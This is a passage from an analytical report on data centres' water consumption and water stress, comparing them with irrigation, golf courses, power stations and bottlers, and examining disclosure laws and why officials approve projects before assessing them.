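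Most of that spread comes from cooling. Masanet's high and low electricity forecasts differ by a factor of two, while the assumed WUE varies by a factor of eleven, from 0.22 to 2.5 litres. The cooling system is also the factor a planning authority could influence by studying a project before approving it.

### National consumption by industry

The table compares industries by the water they consume directly in a year. The irrigation and power station figures come from the USGS compilation for 2015, and the public systems figure comes from the later USGS study that Han and colleagues use. The golf figure comes from a survey by the Golf Course Superintendents Association of America, and the bottled water figure comes from trade sales data.

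| User | Billion gallons consumed a year | Year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | About 26,700 | 2015 | Crops, parks and golf courses |
| Steam-driven power stations | About 1,570 | 2015 | Includes stations that supply data centres; excludes hydropower |
| All customers of public water systems | About 1,540 | Average for 2010–20 | Includes most data centres |
| Golf courses | 340 to 550 | 2020 | 550 is all the water applied; 340 assumes the share consumed is the same as for irrigation generally |
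| Data centres | 17.4 | 2023 | On-site use, AI and other computing |
| Beverage makers | At least 16 | 2023 | Bottled water sold; excludes beer, soft drinks and losses in the factory |
| Semiconductor plants | No official figure | – | The USGS does not separate them from other industry |

The figures in the table are for different years, but the gaps at the top are too large for this to change the order. Irrigation consumes about 1,500 times as much water as data centres, and golf courses at least 20 times as much. Even the upper end of Han and colleagues' 2030 baseline, 110 billion gallons, would be less than the lower figure for golf courses. The comparison with beverage makers is less exact, because bottled water is only part of that industry.

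ITIF puts data centres' direct and indirect water consumption together at less than 1% of the national total, which fits the table. The Congressional Research Service says direct use alone is about 2%, which cannot be right given its own figures. If 17 billion gallons were 2% of national consumption, the total would be 850 billion gallons a year, little more than half of what customers of public water systems alone consume.

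### Individual sites

Data centres' water use looks much larger next to that of other buildings on the same mains. Cooley and Shimabuku collected water withdrawal figures for 65 data centres around the world and compared them with figures from a 2012 federal survey for US commercial buildings larger than 200,000 square feet. The table also includes other users. The golf figure is the national survey total divided by roughly 14,000 facilities, and the power station figure uses ITIF's average of 0.47 gallons per kilowatt-hour.

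| Site | Average withdrawal, gallons a day | Approximate consumption, gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| Large warehouse | 3,000 | No figure |
| Large office building | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| Large hospital | 74,000 | No figure |
| Average golf facility | 110,000 | 70,000 to 110,000 |
| Median data centre of the 65 | 121,000 | 90,000 |
| Average of the three largest users among the 65 | 3.1 million | 2.3 million |
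| TSMC's first chip factory in Phoenix (planned) | 4.7 million | 0.9 million |
| 1,000-megawatt steam power station at full output | Depends on the cooling system | 11 million |

The ranking depends on whether water use is measured by withdrawal or consumption. The chip factory withdraws more than the data centres that use the most water, but if it evaporates about 20% of its water, as Han and colleagues estimate for manufacturing generally, it consumes less than half as much as they do. Withdrawal affects other customers on the same mains, while consumption affects towns downstream.

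Industry representatives often say that most data centres use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 study by Virginia's legislature. In Cooley and Shimabuku's sample, 91% of sites withdrew more than the average large office, and the median site withdrew 6.7 times as much. That sample leans towards sites that use a lot of water because it comes largely from Google and Microsoft, and some entries may be whole campuses. Virginia, by contrast, has many dry-cooled buildings. Both findings may be accurate for the sites they cover, but a council could not use either to work out how much water a proposed 300-megawatt campus will need.

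A data centre in Botetourt County, Virginia, could eventually need 8 million gallons of water per day (MGD). Han and colleagues cite a report that this is about 30 times the use of the town's largest water customer, a beverage bottler, which implies that the bottler uses about 0.27 MGD. The ratio probably exaggerates the difference over a year, because it seems to compare the data centre's use on its hottest day with the bottler's ordinary use.

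### The case that data centres use little water

The writer Andy Masley, whose essays include *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* (2025), argues that public worry about data centres' water use is far out of proportion to the amount they use. Data centres consume a tiny share of the country's water, AI accounts for only part of that, and people accept golf courses and water-intensive crops that use many times more. On this view, a town should treat a data centre like any other industrial customer, one that pays for its water and often generates a lot of tax revenue per gallon.

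A single AI answer also uses very little water. Google said in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant consumed 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. A billion such prompts a day would consume about 69,000 gallons, less than one large hospital withdraws. The figure excludes power generation, model training and longer tasks such as making video, but it is good evidence that giving up chatbot questions will save a person almost no water.

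The argument has a local version in Imperial County, where the 160 acres the developer offered to leave unplanted are a tiny part of the valley's hundreds of thousands of irrigated acres, and a farmer can plant another field of alfalfa without a hearing.

ITIF adds that water has become "a convenient hook on which to hang more general opposition" to data centres and AI, because it lets opponents use procedures that can delay a project. Some opponents probably do this. But the think tank also accepts that some regions have real shortages and recommends reviewing the local watershed for large projects, so its argument does not support skipping assessment.

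### What the totals leave out

The sceptics are right that data centres use a small share of the country's water, and cooling them will not use up the national supply. Utilities still have to meet peak demand, however. Han and colleagues estimate that by 2030 data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons per day (MGD) of new peak capacity in the baseline scenario, or 227 to 604 MGD in the optimistic one. For comparison, New York City's average supply is about 1,000 MGD. They value the new capacity in the baseline at $7 billion to $58 billion.

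These estimates add up peaks that would fall on different days in different regions, and assume peak use is 4.5 times the average. They are still more useful than annual totals for deciding who should pay for new pipes. The Iowa data centre whose peak month was 4.3 times its average was its utility's largest customer in 2024 and 2025, although it used relatively little water in the cooler months.

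Golf courses and farms also need most of their water in summer, so the summer peak alone does not distinguish them from data centres. The kind of water they use differs more. At the 65 sites Cooley and Shimabuku studied, 76% of the water withdrawn was drinkable, while Han and colleagues put the share for golf courses at around 10% or less. A golf course that pumps from its own pond may harm a stream, but it does not use treatment-plant capacity.

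Comparisons with food have a similar flaw. The usual figure for a hamburger includes the rain that fell on the cattle's feed crops, and according to Han and colleagues, less than 2% of the water used to produce the meat may come from public systems. Comparing that total with a data centre's on-site use counts rain as equivalent to treated tap water.

Comparing a data centre's water consumption with other users' intake can also make data centres look smaller. EPRI (2025), the electricity industry's research institute, estimates that a 150-megawatt data centre of average efficiency uses about 340,000 gallons a day. This is a consumption figure because it is based on WUE. The average US home takes in 138 gallons a day for indoor use, so the data centre appears to match about 2,500 homes. But if a home consumes only a tenth of what it takes in, the data centre consumes as much as about 25,000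 homes. Masanet warns against mixing the two measures and recommends comparing consumption only with consumption.

### How approval treats other large water users

In most of the United States, a bottling plant or chip factory that connects to the mains faces much the same capacity check as a data centre, and it seldom needs a new study if the utility's permit has room. Approval before assessment is therefore common in American water supply, and a bottler could benefit from it as easily as a data centre. Norwalk, Iowa, a city of about 15,000 people, reserves 0.65 million gallons a day for new large users, which would be enough for a bottler that needs 0.5 million.

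Power stations often face stricter water rules than data centres. According to ITIF, California and Arizona require power-station developers seeking site approval to evaluate water-saving options, including dry cooling. Federal rules also limit the harm that power stations' cooling-water intakes do to fish, and set national discharge standards. Most data centres face no equivalent test, although they too use water mainly to get rid of heat.

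Bottlers face closer scrutiny when they pump their own water. Michigan requires a special approval, with public notice and comment, before a company can bottle more than 200,000 gallons a day from a new or enlarged source. In 2018 the state let Nestlé raise pumping at one well from 250 to 400 gallons a minute, or about 576,000 gallons a day. More than 80,000 people had objected, but officials said the application met the legal standard. A bottler that uses city mains water can avoid that process, just as a data centre can.

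Chip factories faced pressure for speed before AI data centres did. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered them federal grants, which could trigger review under NEPA. In October 2024 Congress exempted many of these projects from that review, including those that began construction by the end of that year, after supporters argued that delay would weaken the country against its rivals. State law can still require an environmental study. Micron's planned complex near Syracuse, New York, which could eventually use 48 million gallons of water a day, went through a full environmental impact statement before work began in January 2026.

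European law also treats these users unevenly. The EU directive on environmental assessment requires a study for every large thermal power station and lists breweries among the projects that authorities must screen. It does not mention data centres, so authorities have to fit them under broader headings such as industrial estates or urban development. How the directive applies to a data centre therefore depends partly on how an official classifies it.

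American lawmakers have begun to single out data centres for tougher treatment as well as faster approval. Masanet counts more than 120 local, state and federal policies on their water use introduced since January 2025. Some utilities acted earlier. In 2022, the utility serving West Des Moines, Iowa, said it would consider further data centres only if they could "significantly reduce peak water usage from the current levels". The condition is reasonable, but it would be fairer to apply it to every large customer with a summer peak.

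ITIF reports that in Ohio's Lake Erie basin, any facility that proposes to withdraw more than 1 MGD must get a consumptive-use permit and show that it will do no significant harm, whatever its business. A data centre supplied by a utility could still avoid the rule, because the utility makes the withdrawal. According to the Water Foundation, some states and cities are already extending data-centre reporting duties and moratoriums to other large industrial users. A rule triggered by the customer's own peak-day demand and yearly consumption would cover a bottler or chip factory that uses a lot of water, but would exempt a dry-cooled data centre.

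## What is known about local water stress

Whether a data centre's water use harms anyone depends on where the water comes from. People use "water stress" for three kinds of local shortage. A river basin can run short because farms, towns and factories already use most of the water that rain and snow replace each year. A utility can lack peak capacity because its treatment plant and pipes cannot deliver enough on the hottest days, even when its reservoir is full. A neighbour can lose water from a well, or pressure at the tap, because of nearby activity. Each shortage needs its own evidence, but people on both sides of the argument often treat evidence of one as if it settled the others.

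The Columbia River could supply many large data centres at The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,000 people, but the city's water system needs a bigger reservoir to serve more of them. Akinade and colleagues report that a standard 250-megawatt site would take almost none of the river flow available there in a drought, after 30% is reserved for the environment, compared with about 43% at Phoenix. (The Phoenix figure may overstate the danger, because the city stores water for dry years and imports more by canal.) Yet Google's data centres in The Dalles used about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's annual consumption, according to *Thirst for Data*, a survey of state laws by Anderson and Stellato.

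### The basin index

Most claims about data centres in dry places rest on one index:

Water stress = yearly demand for water in a basin ÷ the basin's renewable supply

The World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, publishes the best-known measure of water stress in its Aqueduct atlas. A score above 40% counts as high stress and above 80% as extremely high. *Beneath the surface*, a study by the financial data company S&P Global, uses the same threshold of 40 and puts 43% of the world's data centres in high-stress areas.

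If a basin's rivers and aquifers renew 1,000 million gallons a day and its users demand 450 million, its water-stress score is 45%, the ratio of demand to renewable supply. A data centre that takes another 2 million gallons a day raises the score to 45.2%. The basin is highly stressed with or without the data centre, so the score cannot show that the data centre caused harm. A high score identifies places where a new user is likely to compete with existing ones. A project in a basin with a low score can still strain local supply, because the same 2 million gallons a day could take all the spare capacity of a small town's treatment plant.

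A better test measures how much the data centre changes the water-stress score in each month. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) sets out a model that does this. For each month, the model divides water consumption in a small river basin by the supply. It then repeats the calculation with the data centre added, including the extra water that power stations evaporate to generate its electricity. The difference between the two results is the data centre's contribution.

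Yearly averages can hide months of water stress. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) examined 4,147 data-centre locations in the United States and found that nearly 75% face water stress in at least one month, but only 12% face it all year.

The index also ignores how a site cools its computers, so a dry-cooled building in Nevada counts the same as one with cooling towers. *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal* (2025) tried to correct for this by combining the water that Google's US data centres consume with the stress of the regions they are in. By this measure, sites in medium-stress regions had more than twice the impact of those in high-stress regions, because some of the sites that consume the most water are in wetter places. The study covers only one company, and its result depends on how the method weights future stress against present stress, but it is a good reason not to rank sites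 by the index alone.

### The two-thirds claim

The claim that two-thirds of new American data centres are in areas of high water stress is probably the most repeated statistic on the subject. It comes from *The AI Boom Is Draining Water From the Areas That Need It Most*, a Bloomberg analysis of May 2025 by Leonardo Nicoletti, Michelle Ma and Dina Bass. They matched site locations from the market research firm DC Byte with the World Resources Institute's water-stress data.

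The wording of the finding has changed as others have repeated it. Cooley and Shimabuku report that the analysis covered data centres "built or in development since 2022". The Water Foundation gives the figure as two-thirds of "new data center construction", which suggests that building has already begun. Developers abandon many projects that are only in development. By the Water Foundation's count, local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

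Other published figures sound similar but measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* reported a Guardian analysis that also found about two-thirds, but for drought rather than water stress.

| Share of sites | Which sites | What the analysts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly a third | US data centres, in a 2024 study by Planet Tracker that Cooley and Shimabuku cite | High or extremely high water stress |
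| 43% | 9,055 data centres worldwide (S&P Global) | High water stress |
| Two-thirds | US data centres built or in development since 2022 (Bloomberg) | High water stress |
| 64% (517 of 809) | Planned US data centres (the Guardian) | Drought in the past year |

Drought is a shortfall against a place's normal rainfall, while water stress is demand relative to supply. A wet state can be in drought, as Georgia was in 2026, and a desert city can have extreme water stress even when its weather is ordinary. The Guardian's figure therefore doesn't confirm Bloomberg's, though the two are nearly the same.

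If the first and third rows are both right, new projects are about twice as likely as existing ones to be in a stressed basin, though the studies used different lists of sites, which could account for part of the gap. Cooley and Shimabuku conclude that water is not a major factor in where companies build. *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Google's sites, because many of the sites that use the most water are in less stressed regions. Both can be true if companies build in dry basins when land and power are cheap there, but put the cooling systems that use the most water elsewhere. Bloomberg counted sites rather than gallons, so its figure cannot settle this. The figure supports assessing new projects carefully, but it isn't evidence that two-thirds of them will make a shortage worse.

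### What utilities have measured

There is less evidence about peak capacity than about basins, but some of it is metered. The best public record is in Iowa, where West Des Moines Water Works publishes monthly financial reports that list its 20 largest customers. Han and colleagues used the reports for 2022 to 2025 to calculate that one data centre used 4.3 times as much water in its busiest month as in an average month. The figure includes water for toilets and kitchens, which varies less, so the ratio for cooling alone is probably higher.

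All the other large customers had much steadier demand once the researchers excluded August 2023, when a corporate campus used about 15 million gallons, more than ten times its average. Han and colleagues attribute the spike to construction, and the city's permit records support this explanation. Excluding the month is reasonable because the spike did not recur, although a utility still has to supply water for construction while it lasts.

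The utility metered the water for billing, so its figures are stronger evidence than a company's forecast. They show heavy summer demand but not a shortage. The closest sign of strain is the utility's 2022 statement that it would consider more data centres only if they cut their peak use.

Two other utilities have published data that point to different peaks. In the part of The Dalles' network where a data centre with cooling towers accounts for most of the demand, water use on the busiest day was 2.21 times the average. Data centres served by Prince William Water in Virginia peaked at 10 times their average in 2024. The estimated peak for Northern Virginia as a whole is 3.5 to 3.7 times the average, because sites with different cooling systems don't all peak together. A planner who used a figure from another town could therefore be wrong by a factor of four or five.

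Google's annual water use in The Dalles has also grown quickly. Gioino (2026), in *America's data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price*, reports that Google used 355 million gallons there in 2021, so its use rose by about 55% over the next four years. Before the 2021 figure became public, a newspaper requested it and the city sued to withhold it as a trade secret. Google paid for the lawsuit.

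Many utilities have little spare capacity for data centres. According to Han and colleagues, more than half of California's urban water suppliers report no annual surplus. The problem may spread as the industry moves to rural areas, where water systems are often small. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Pew Research Center analysis which found that 87% of existing US data centres are in urban areas, but more than two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas.

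### Newton County, Georgia

Newton County, east of Atlanta, has a Meta data centre and is the best-known American example of local harm. Most accounts go back to a 2025 New York Times report. *Protect Your Water from Data Centers and Large Industrial Projects* (Horwitt and Raffensperger, 2026), a guide for communities that want to restrict large water users, quotes the report. The Times report describes damaged wells, rising bills and a coming shortage together, but the evidence for each is different.

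The shortage of peak capacity is the best documented. Han and colleagues report that the county's existing system could not supply the 6 million gallons per day that a proposed data centre, separate from the existing Meta campus, requested in 2025. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority said. The shortfall is evidence that the county has little spare capacity, but it does not show that anyone has gone without water.

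The Times also cited a 2024 report forecasting a water deficit in the county by 2030. Residents could face rationing if the water authority cannot upgrade its facilities, so the outcome depends on money and building work as well as on data centres.

Blair Northen, the mayor of Mansfield, a town in the county, told the Times that water rates would rise by 33% over two years. Rates normally rise by about 2% a year. Han and colleagues link the increase to upgrades for large industrial users and future growth, and note that outside funding could reduce it. Data centres are therefore probably part of the cause, but no published figure separates their share from the cost of serving new homes and other businesses.

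The damage to wells is an allegation. Gioino writes that the Meta data centre "reportedly disrupted" private wells nearby, and that families had to haul water and replace appliances clogged with sediment. A Meta spokesperson replied that an outside study commissioned by the company found that its data centre had nothing to do with the well problems.

The residents' problems may be real even if cooling did not cause them. If the campus takes its water from the mains, as nearly all data centres do, its cooling doesn't draw on the neighbours' wells. Construction is a more plausible cause, because blasting and digging can stir up sediment, and pumping out a deep excavation can lower shallow groundwater. But old wells also clog on their own, and a dry spell can lower the water table. Meta paid for the study that cleared it, so a test by a state agency would be more credible. The best evidence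 would be a record of water levels and quality in the nearby wells from before construction. An environmental assessment could have produced one cheaply, and without it neither the families nor Meta can easily prove their case.

Regulators don't always know about a site's own pumping either. Gioino reports that in 2025 Iowa officials found 40 wells without permits at a Cedar Rapids data-centre site belonging to QTS, the company behind the Fayette County campus. Complaints about tap pressure are also hard to resolve, as the unbilled connections in Fayette County showed.

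### Counties with and without data centres

Single cases cannot show whether data centres usually affect local water. Simply comparing counties with and without data centres would be misleading, because companies choose counties that are already growing, and these use more water anyway. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*.

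The economists looked for influences on where data centres are built that are unrelated to a county's recent growth. Data centres need to connect to the long-distance fibre-optic network, which new buildings can join only in some places. Companies often laid the cables along railway lines and similar corridors. The economists scored counties on how cheaply builders could run long-distance routes over the terrain and on historical access to the network. They then combined these scores with the growth of large data centres outside the United States, which reflects worldwide demand rather than local conditions. The resulting measure did not predict how counties fared before the modern expansion of data centres, which supports the method.

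Counties more exposed to data centres by this measure had lasting increases in withdrawals by public water systems. They also gained jobs and businesses, and their house prices rose. Altiorem's *Data centers and local economies in the age of AI*, a summary of the paper, gives the period as 1995 to 2020.

This study is the best evidence that data centres raise local water demand in general. The increase it finds includes more than cooling, because new jobs bring new residents who also use water. Withdrawals can rise without causing a shortage, and the study doesn't measure peak days, river levels or private wells. It also ends before the boom in AI data centres. Newer sites are much larger, which would tend to raise the effect, but some use dry cooling, which would lower it.

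### Saving water can strain the power grid

A town with a water shortage can refuse to supply a data centre or insist on dry cooling. Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, mostly on the hottest days. Technology companies say evaporative cooling uses 25 to 35% less. Han and colleagues quote this figure for a Louisiana project that Ren identifies as Amazon's.

If evaporative cooling cuts a whole site's power use by 25 to 35% compared with dry cooling, dry cooling would take a lot of extra power. A site whose computers draw 100 megawatts would draw 110 in total if evaporative cooling and other equipment add 10%, which is typical of the largest operators. The same site with dry cooling would draw 147 to 169 megawatts, or 37 to 59 more.

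Generating that extra power also uses water. If the dry-cooled site needed it all day, steam-driven power stations would consume about 0.4 to 0.7 million gallons to supply it, at ITIF's average of 0.47 gallons per kilowatt-hour. An evaporative site of the same size might consume about 1.3 million gallons on site on such a day, plus about 1.2 million at power stations, for a total of about 2.5 million. The dry-cooled site's total would be 1.7 to 1.9 million, all of it at power stations, so dry cooling would still cut water consumption by about a quarter to a third. Its larger drawback is the strain on the grid, which has to supply the extra power when air conditioners across the region are already running.

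The companies benefit from evaporative cooling because water is cheaper than electricity for many operators, so their range is probably near the upper end of what to expect. The gap is also much smaller over a full year. In Han and colleagues' comparison of two data centres that one company runs in Nevada, the mostly dry-cooled one used 6 to 10% more electricity per unit of computing. But grid operators, like water utilities, have to plan for the hottest afternoon.

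The extra electricity demand may also strain a different river. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes research by Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard, who treat cooling water and power-station water as two separate problems. When a town insists on dry cooling, people living near the power station have no say. This matters less if the power comes from wind or solar, which use very little water.

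Dry cooling can also hide a shortage of water capacity. Many data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, use little water, partly because the utility may not have had enough capacity when they connected. Han and colleagues call this "unmet" demand and note that public debate often treats it as no demand.

The trade-off between saving water and saving electricity varies by country. Thames Water, Britain's largest water utility, has discussed restricting data centres' water use in the hottest periods. Britain's electricity demand peaks in winter, so dry cooling on a hot day strains its grid less than it would in Louisiana or Georgia. To make a sensible decision about cooling, the water utility and the grid operator need to compare the days when each system is under the most strain, but in most places no one requires them to.

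### What operators have to disclose

Researchers cannot answer most questions about local water stress because they lack three facts about each site: its peak-day water use, the source of its water, and its metered use since opening. Of the studies that Masanet assessed, 40% analysed water stress or scarcity in some way, and another 26% only discussed or briefly acknowledged it. Most did not assess water use at the level of the local supply.

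Sultana and Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond PUE*, examined how much can be learned from public records about three sites in Illinois. For a 14-building campus in Yorkville, the developers' estimate of water use went from 500,000 gallons a day to 310,000, then up to 350,000, and finally down to 42,500 when the design changed to air cooling. The city will charge penalties if the site uses more than 71,400 gallons on any day, which gives the developers some reason to keep to the last estimate. An assessment based on the first estimate would not have described the final design.

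In DeKalb, the city limits Meta's data centre to 200,000 gallons a day and reads the meter itself, but it doesn't publish the readings. In Sangamon County, the board approved a 600-megawatt project by 17 votes to 10 in April 2026 without any public limit on its water use. The developer has said it intends to use closed-loop cooling. Sultana and Ahmed conclude that no one could verify water use at any of the three sites from public records alone.

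No US federal law requires data centres to disclose their water use, according to GEAA's *Data Centers in Texas* (2026), and Texas has no such law either. The Environmental Protection Agency said in June 2026 that it would not set national standards for data centres. Some states have begun to pass their own laws. The table covers New Jersey's law, described in Nieto-Munoz's *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use* (2026), and four others that Anderson and Stellato list as enacted by June 2026.

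| State | What the law requires | Measure of water it uses |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Operators report their water use and sources to the state's utilities board twice a year | Peak daily use |
| Utah | Operators of new large sites report expected use before construction and actual use every year; the state publishes the figures site by site | Annual withdrawal |
| Minnesota | The state must make sure that large projects consider ways to save water, and can require a test of the aquifer | More than 100 million gallons a year |
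| Florida | Large data centres that apply for a state water permit list every source and loss, and the state must hold a hearing | Average of at least 100,000 gallons a day |
| Idaho | New data centres may evaporate water for cooling only if a public water system supplies it | None |

New Jersey's law is the most useful for a utility because it requires peak-day water use to be reported. Minnesota's law closes a gap that exists in most states by requiring a review when a utility plans to supply a large data centre under an existing permit, even if that permit has unused capacity. But its annual threshold would miss a site that uses little water over the year and a lot in July. Idaho's rule protects neighbours' wells from a data centre's pumping but shifts the demand to town water systems.

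California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on data-centre water in 2025, according to LAist's *Newsom vetoed a data center water bill last year* (2026). In May 2026, a report by the think tank Next10 and Santa Clara University found that the state's patchwork of rules let operators avoid disclosing their actual water use, according to Mizuguchi's *Data centers are guzzling California’s water. We have no idea how much*. On 21 September, Newsom signed seven laws that require data-centre operators to disclose water use and undergo additional environmental review, according to Maxwell's *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (2026).

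Since 2024, the European Union has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their yearly water use. It publishes only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole, so a town cannot use them to find out how much water a particular data centre uses.

Timing and penalties also affect how useful these laws are. Utah requires a new site's forecast at least 90 days before construction begins. The council may already have approved the land use by then, although it must notify the water provider before it votes. An operator that fails to report after a warning faces a fine of up to $100 a day, which is trivial for a company building a data centre.

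## Whether urgency about AI drives the approvals

Poor disclosure helps explain why early approvals go unnoticed, but not why officials grant them. Many critics blame urgency about AI, but old rules, local budgets and short-staffed planning offices could also explain the approvals.

### What the critics claim

*Myths of AI Data Centers Aren't the Future of American Prosperity* (2026), by the research group Data & Society, argues that a focus on national security or energy dominance "is leading to hasty, deregulated construction". The Consumer Federation of America, writing about Elon Musk's xAI, expects that permitting rules "will bend in favor of AI development".

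Other critics treat the urgency as a pretext. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, a guide for campaigners, objects to the spread of data centres and to "the acceleration of AI technologies used to justify it". Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) blames "the ginned-up urgency of winning an AI race", which it calls an industry-led hype cycle. On this view, commercial interest drives the approvals and the AI race is an excuse, so companies would look for another if they lost it.

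Foxglove, one of the two groups that sued over the Iver data centre, makes a narrower complaint. Its statement *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case* accuses ministers of "forcing it through against the wishes of the local council" and never mentions AI. Krista Meredith, who lives near the Amazon-backed site in Canton, Ohio, told Willson that she had not expected "a very reckless fast procedure". She was objecting to the speed, and her remark does not address the motive.

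Urgency about AI could lead to more early approvals in two ways. Officials might lower their standards because they think AI is important, or companies might rush to build, so that more and larger projects pass through existing gaps. Only the first involves a change in how officials decide.

### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative to urgency about AI as an explanation for the approvals is that they follow from general rules. A utility that has not reached its permit limit can supply any large customer, and a ministerial approval covers any use the zoning code lists.

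Competition for money is another explanation for the approvals. AI Now itself argues that local and state systems often put attracting business ahead of the cost to residents. It cites figures from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, showing that at least ten states lose more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to data centres and that Texas lost over $1 billion in 2025. The few states that have calculated their returns lose between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar they spend on sales-tax exemptions. Crook County in Oregon, which hosts Meta and Apple data centres, gave up $29 million in property tax from companies in 2024.

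A bad deal for a state can still be a good one for a county. The state bears most of the cost of a sales-tax exemption, while the county that hosts the site may collect property tax and fees and get a new water main. The councillors who vote on the project see the county's figures. Heatmap News, which covers energy and climate, reported that a school district publicly supported a Google data centre because of the tax revenue it would bring, though the project failed.

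A council that expects its neighbour to approve a data centre also has less reason to insist on a water study, whatever its members think about AI. "Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate," Professor Aldrich says in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*. The AI Now Institute gives the example of a project that was moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis, Tennessee. On a smaller scale, Sebastian Rucci took his plans from the city of Imperial to the county.

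Secrecy has a separate effect, because it excludes the people most likely to ask for a study. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for the climate consultancy Carbon Direct, describes how Google stayed behind a shell company in Franklin Township, Indiana, for nearly six months, until a public radio reporter identified it in July 2025. Google withdrew that September, minutes before the council was due to vote. Vivek Bharathan, an opponent of a data centre called Project Blue in Tucson, Arizona, made a similar complaint about timing in Tech Policy Press' *Across the US, Activists Are Organizing to Oppose Data Centers*: "What we know now is that this started a long time ago."

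Thin staffing may also matter. Fayette County's short-staffed water department lost track of two industrial connections. In Arizona, by contrast, when the developer Tract proposed a $14 billion data-centre project on county land, professional planners in the neighbouring cities of Goodyear and Buckeye wrote formal letters about building heights and conflicts with their general plans. Neither city could veto the project, but the letters and a growing local campaign led Tract to withdraw all four applications in April 2024.

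These explanations can all be partly right. They do predict different things, though.

| Main cause | What the evidence should look like |
|---|---|
| Officials' urgency about AI | Decisions cite AI, national security or China; exemptions begin after 2022; comparable projects wait longer |
| General rules | The same route is open to pipelines, bottlers and housing, and is older than the AI boom |
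| Competition for revenue | Decisions cite jobs and tax; projects refused in one place reappear nearby |
| Secrecy | Projects that become public early fail more often |
| Thin staffing | Authorities with more planners ask for more information and approve less |

### The reasons officials wrote down

US federal officials state the motive themselves. Trump's executive order cites national security, and the Permitting Council linked SB Energy's Ohio complex to the "global AI technology race".

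Angela Rayner gave different reasons for approving the Iver data centre. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over "serious logical error" in data centre approval*, she cited direct and indirect jobs, the need for data centres and the lack of alternative sites. That need could have reflected urgency about AI. Since December 2024, England's national planning policy has directed councils to find sites for data centres, but it lists them alongside laboratories, gigafactories and freight depots, so it is weak evidence of such urgency.

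The mistake in the screening is further evidence against urgency as the cause, because a minister in no hurry could have made the same mistake when approving a warehouse. The error began at the Planning Inspectorate, which examines such cases for ministers and relied on promises that the permission did not fully secure. In September 2025 government lawyers still argued that officials could secure those promises later, when approving the detailed design. They dropped that argument after the Supreme Court ruled in *CG Fry*, a case about housing and water pollution.

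Local records contain much less evidence. Imperial County's first exemption notice gave only a legal classification, Fayette County's water director cited the customer's size, and the slides for Wilmington's council set out what Amazon would pay. The main themes are money and legal form, but three documents are too few to support a finding. None of them fully records what councillors said before they voted, and councillors may have had competition with China in mind without saying so.

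Carbon Direct has come closest to properly testing whether urgency about AI drives approvals. Gutierrez assembled nearly 500 documents on seven projects, including council minutes, staff reports and records of votes, and used a language model to help sort the arguments for and against each project. All seven projects had failed or stalled, and the published findings are mostly about opponents, so they reveal little about why officials approve projects. A researcher could use the same method on approved projects, counting how many records mention AI, national security or China and how many give only jobs and revenue as reasons. Until someone does this for a few dozen councils, there is too little evidence for confident claims about local motives.

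### Approvals from before the AI boom

Many of the routes to early approval predate the public rush into AI, which began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Wilmington's reservoir contract dates from the early 1990s, Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres from around 2010, and Imperial County's decision to list data centres as a permitted use from 2017. New South Wales began its run of ten approvals in 2021.

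Some disputes also began too early for the current politics to have caused them. In February 2023, before the federal government had declared a race to build data centres, the town council in Warrenton, Virginia, voted 4–3 to give Amazon a permit for one, against its planning commission's recommendation. The case already had most of the features of later ones, including a public-records lawsuit. All four councillors who voted yes lost their seats in November 2024. The new council reversed the approval, and a court later ruled the permit illegal.

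The city board in Peculiar, Missouri, voted 6–0 in April 2024 to rezone land for a $1.5 billion data centre, 15 months before Trump's order. The city, the developer and an unnamed future user of the site had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Six months after the vote, following residents' objections to the secrecy, the board unanimously removed data centres from its zoning code. Secrecy and the hope of investment explain both votes well enough without reference to AI policy.

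Timing is also the best evidence on the other side. The data centre in Milam County, Texas, and the AVAIO project that Cline followed in Arkansas both moved faster after federal wetlands policy changed. Wayne D'Angelo, a lawyer whose clients include energy and manufacturing companies, told Willson that working out which waters needed a federal permit used to "take an incredibly long time", and that many projects can now avoid it because of where they are.

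Those cases show that looser rules speed up data centres. They are weaker evidence that urgency about AI loosened the rules, because the Supreme Court ruling and the EPA guidance apply to every builder. Only the later mention of data centres in Nationwide Permit 39 singled out this industry, and it changed little.

The number and size of data-centre projects have clearly grown since 2022. Gutierrez writes that companies are announcing, siting and permitting large data centres faster than in any comparable wave of energy-intensive building since the shale gas boom of the early 2010s. Some developers also seem to apply before they have settled on a design, as the shifting water estimates that Sultana and Ahmed traced in Yorkville, Illinois, suggest. Early estimates often change during construction, but these would not have changed so much if the company had chosen its cooling system before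 applying. A developer's haste can therefore lead to approval before assessment even when officials follow the rules.

### How officials treat comparable projects

Data centres mostly do not get wetland or mains-water approvals faster than similar projects in other industries, which suggests that urgency about AI is not the main cause of those approvals. The *Sackett* ruling also helps pipelines and housing estates, and a bottling plant faces the same capacity check for mains water.

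The treatment differs at the federal level, where the executive order gives data centres loans, exclusions and priority that a bottler cannot get. But chip factories had already benefited from an argument about foreign rivals when they received an exemption in 2024.

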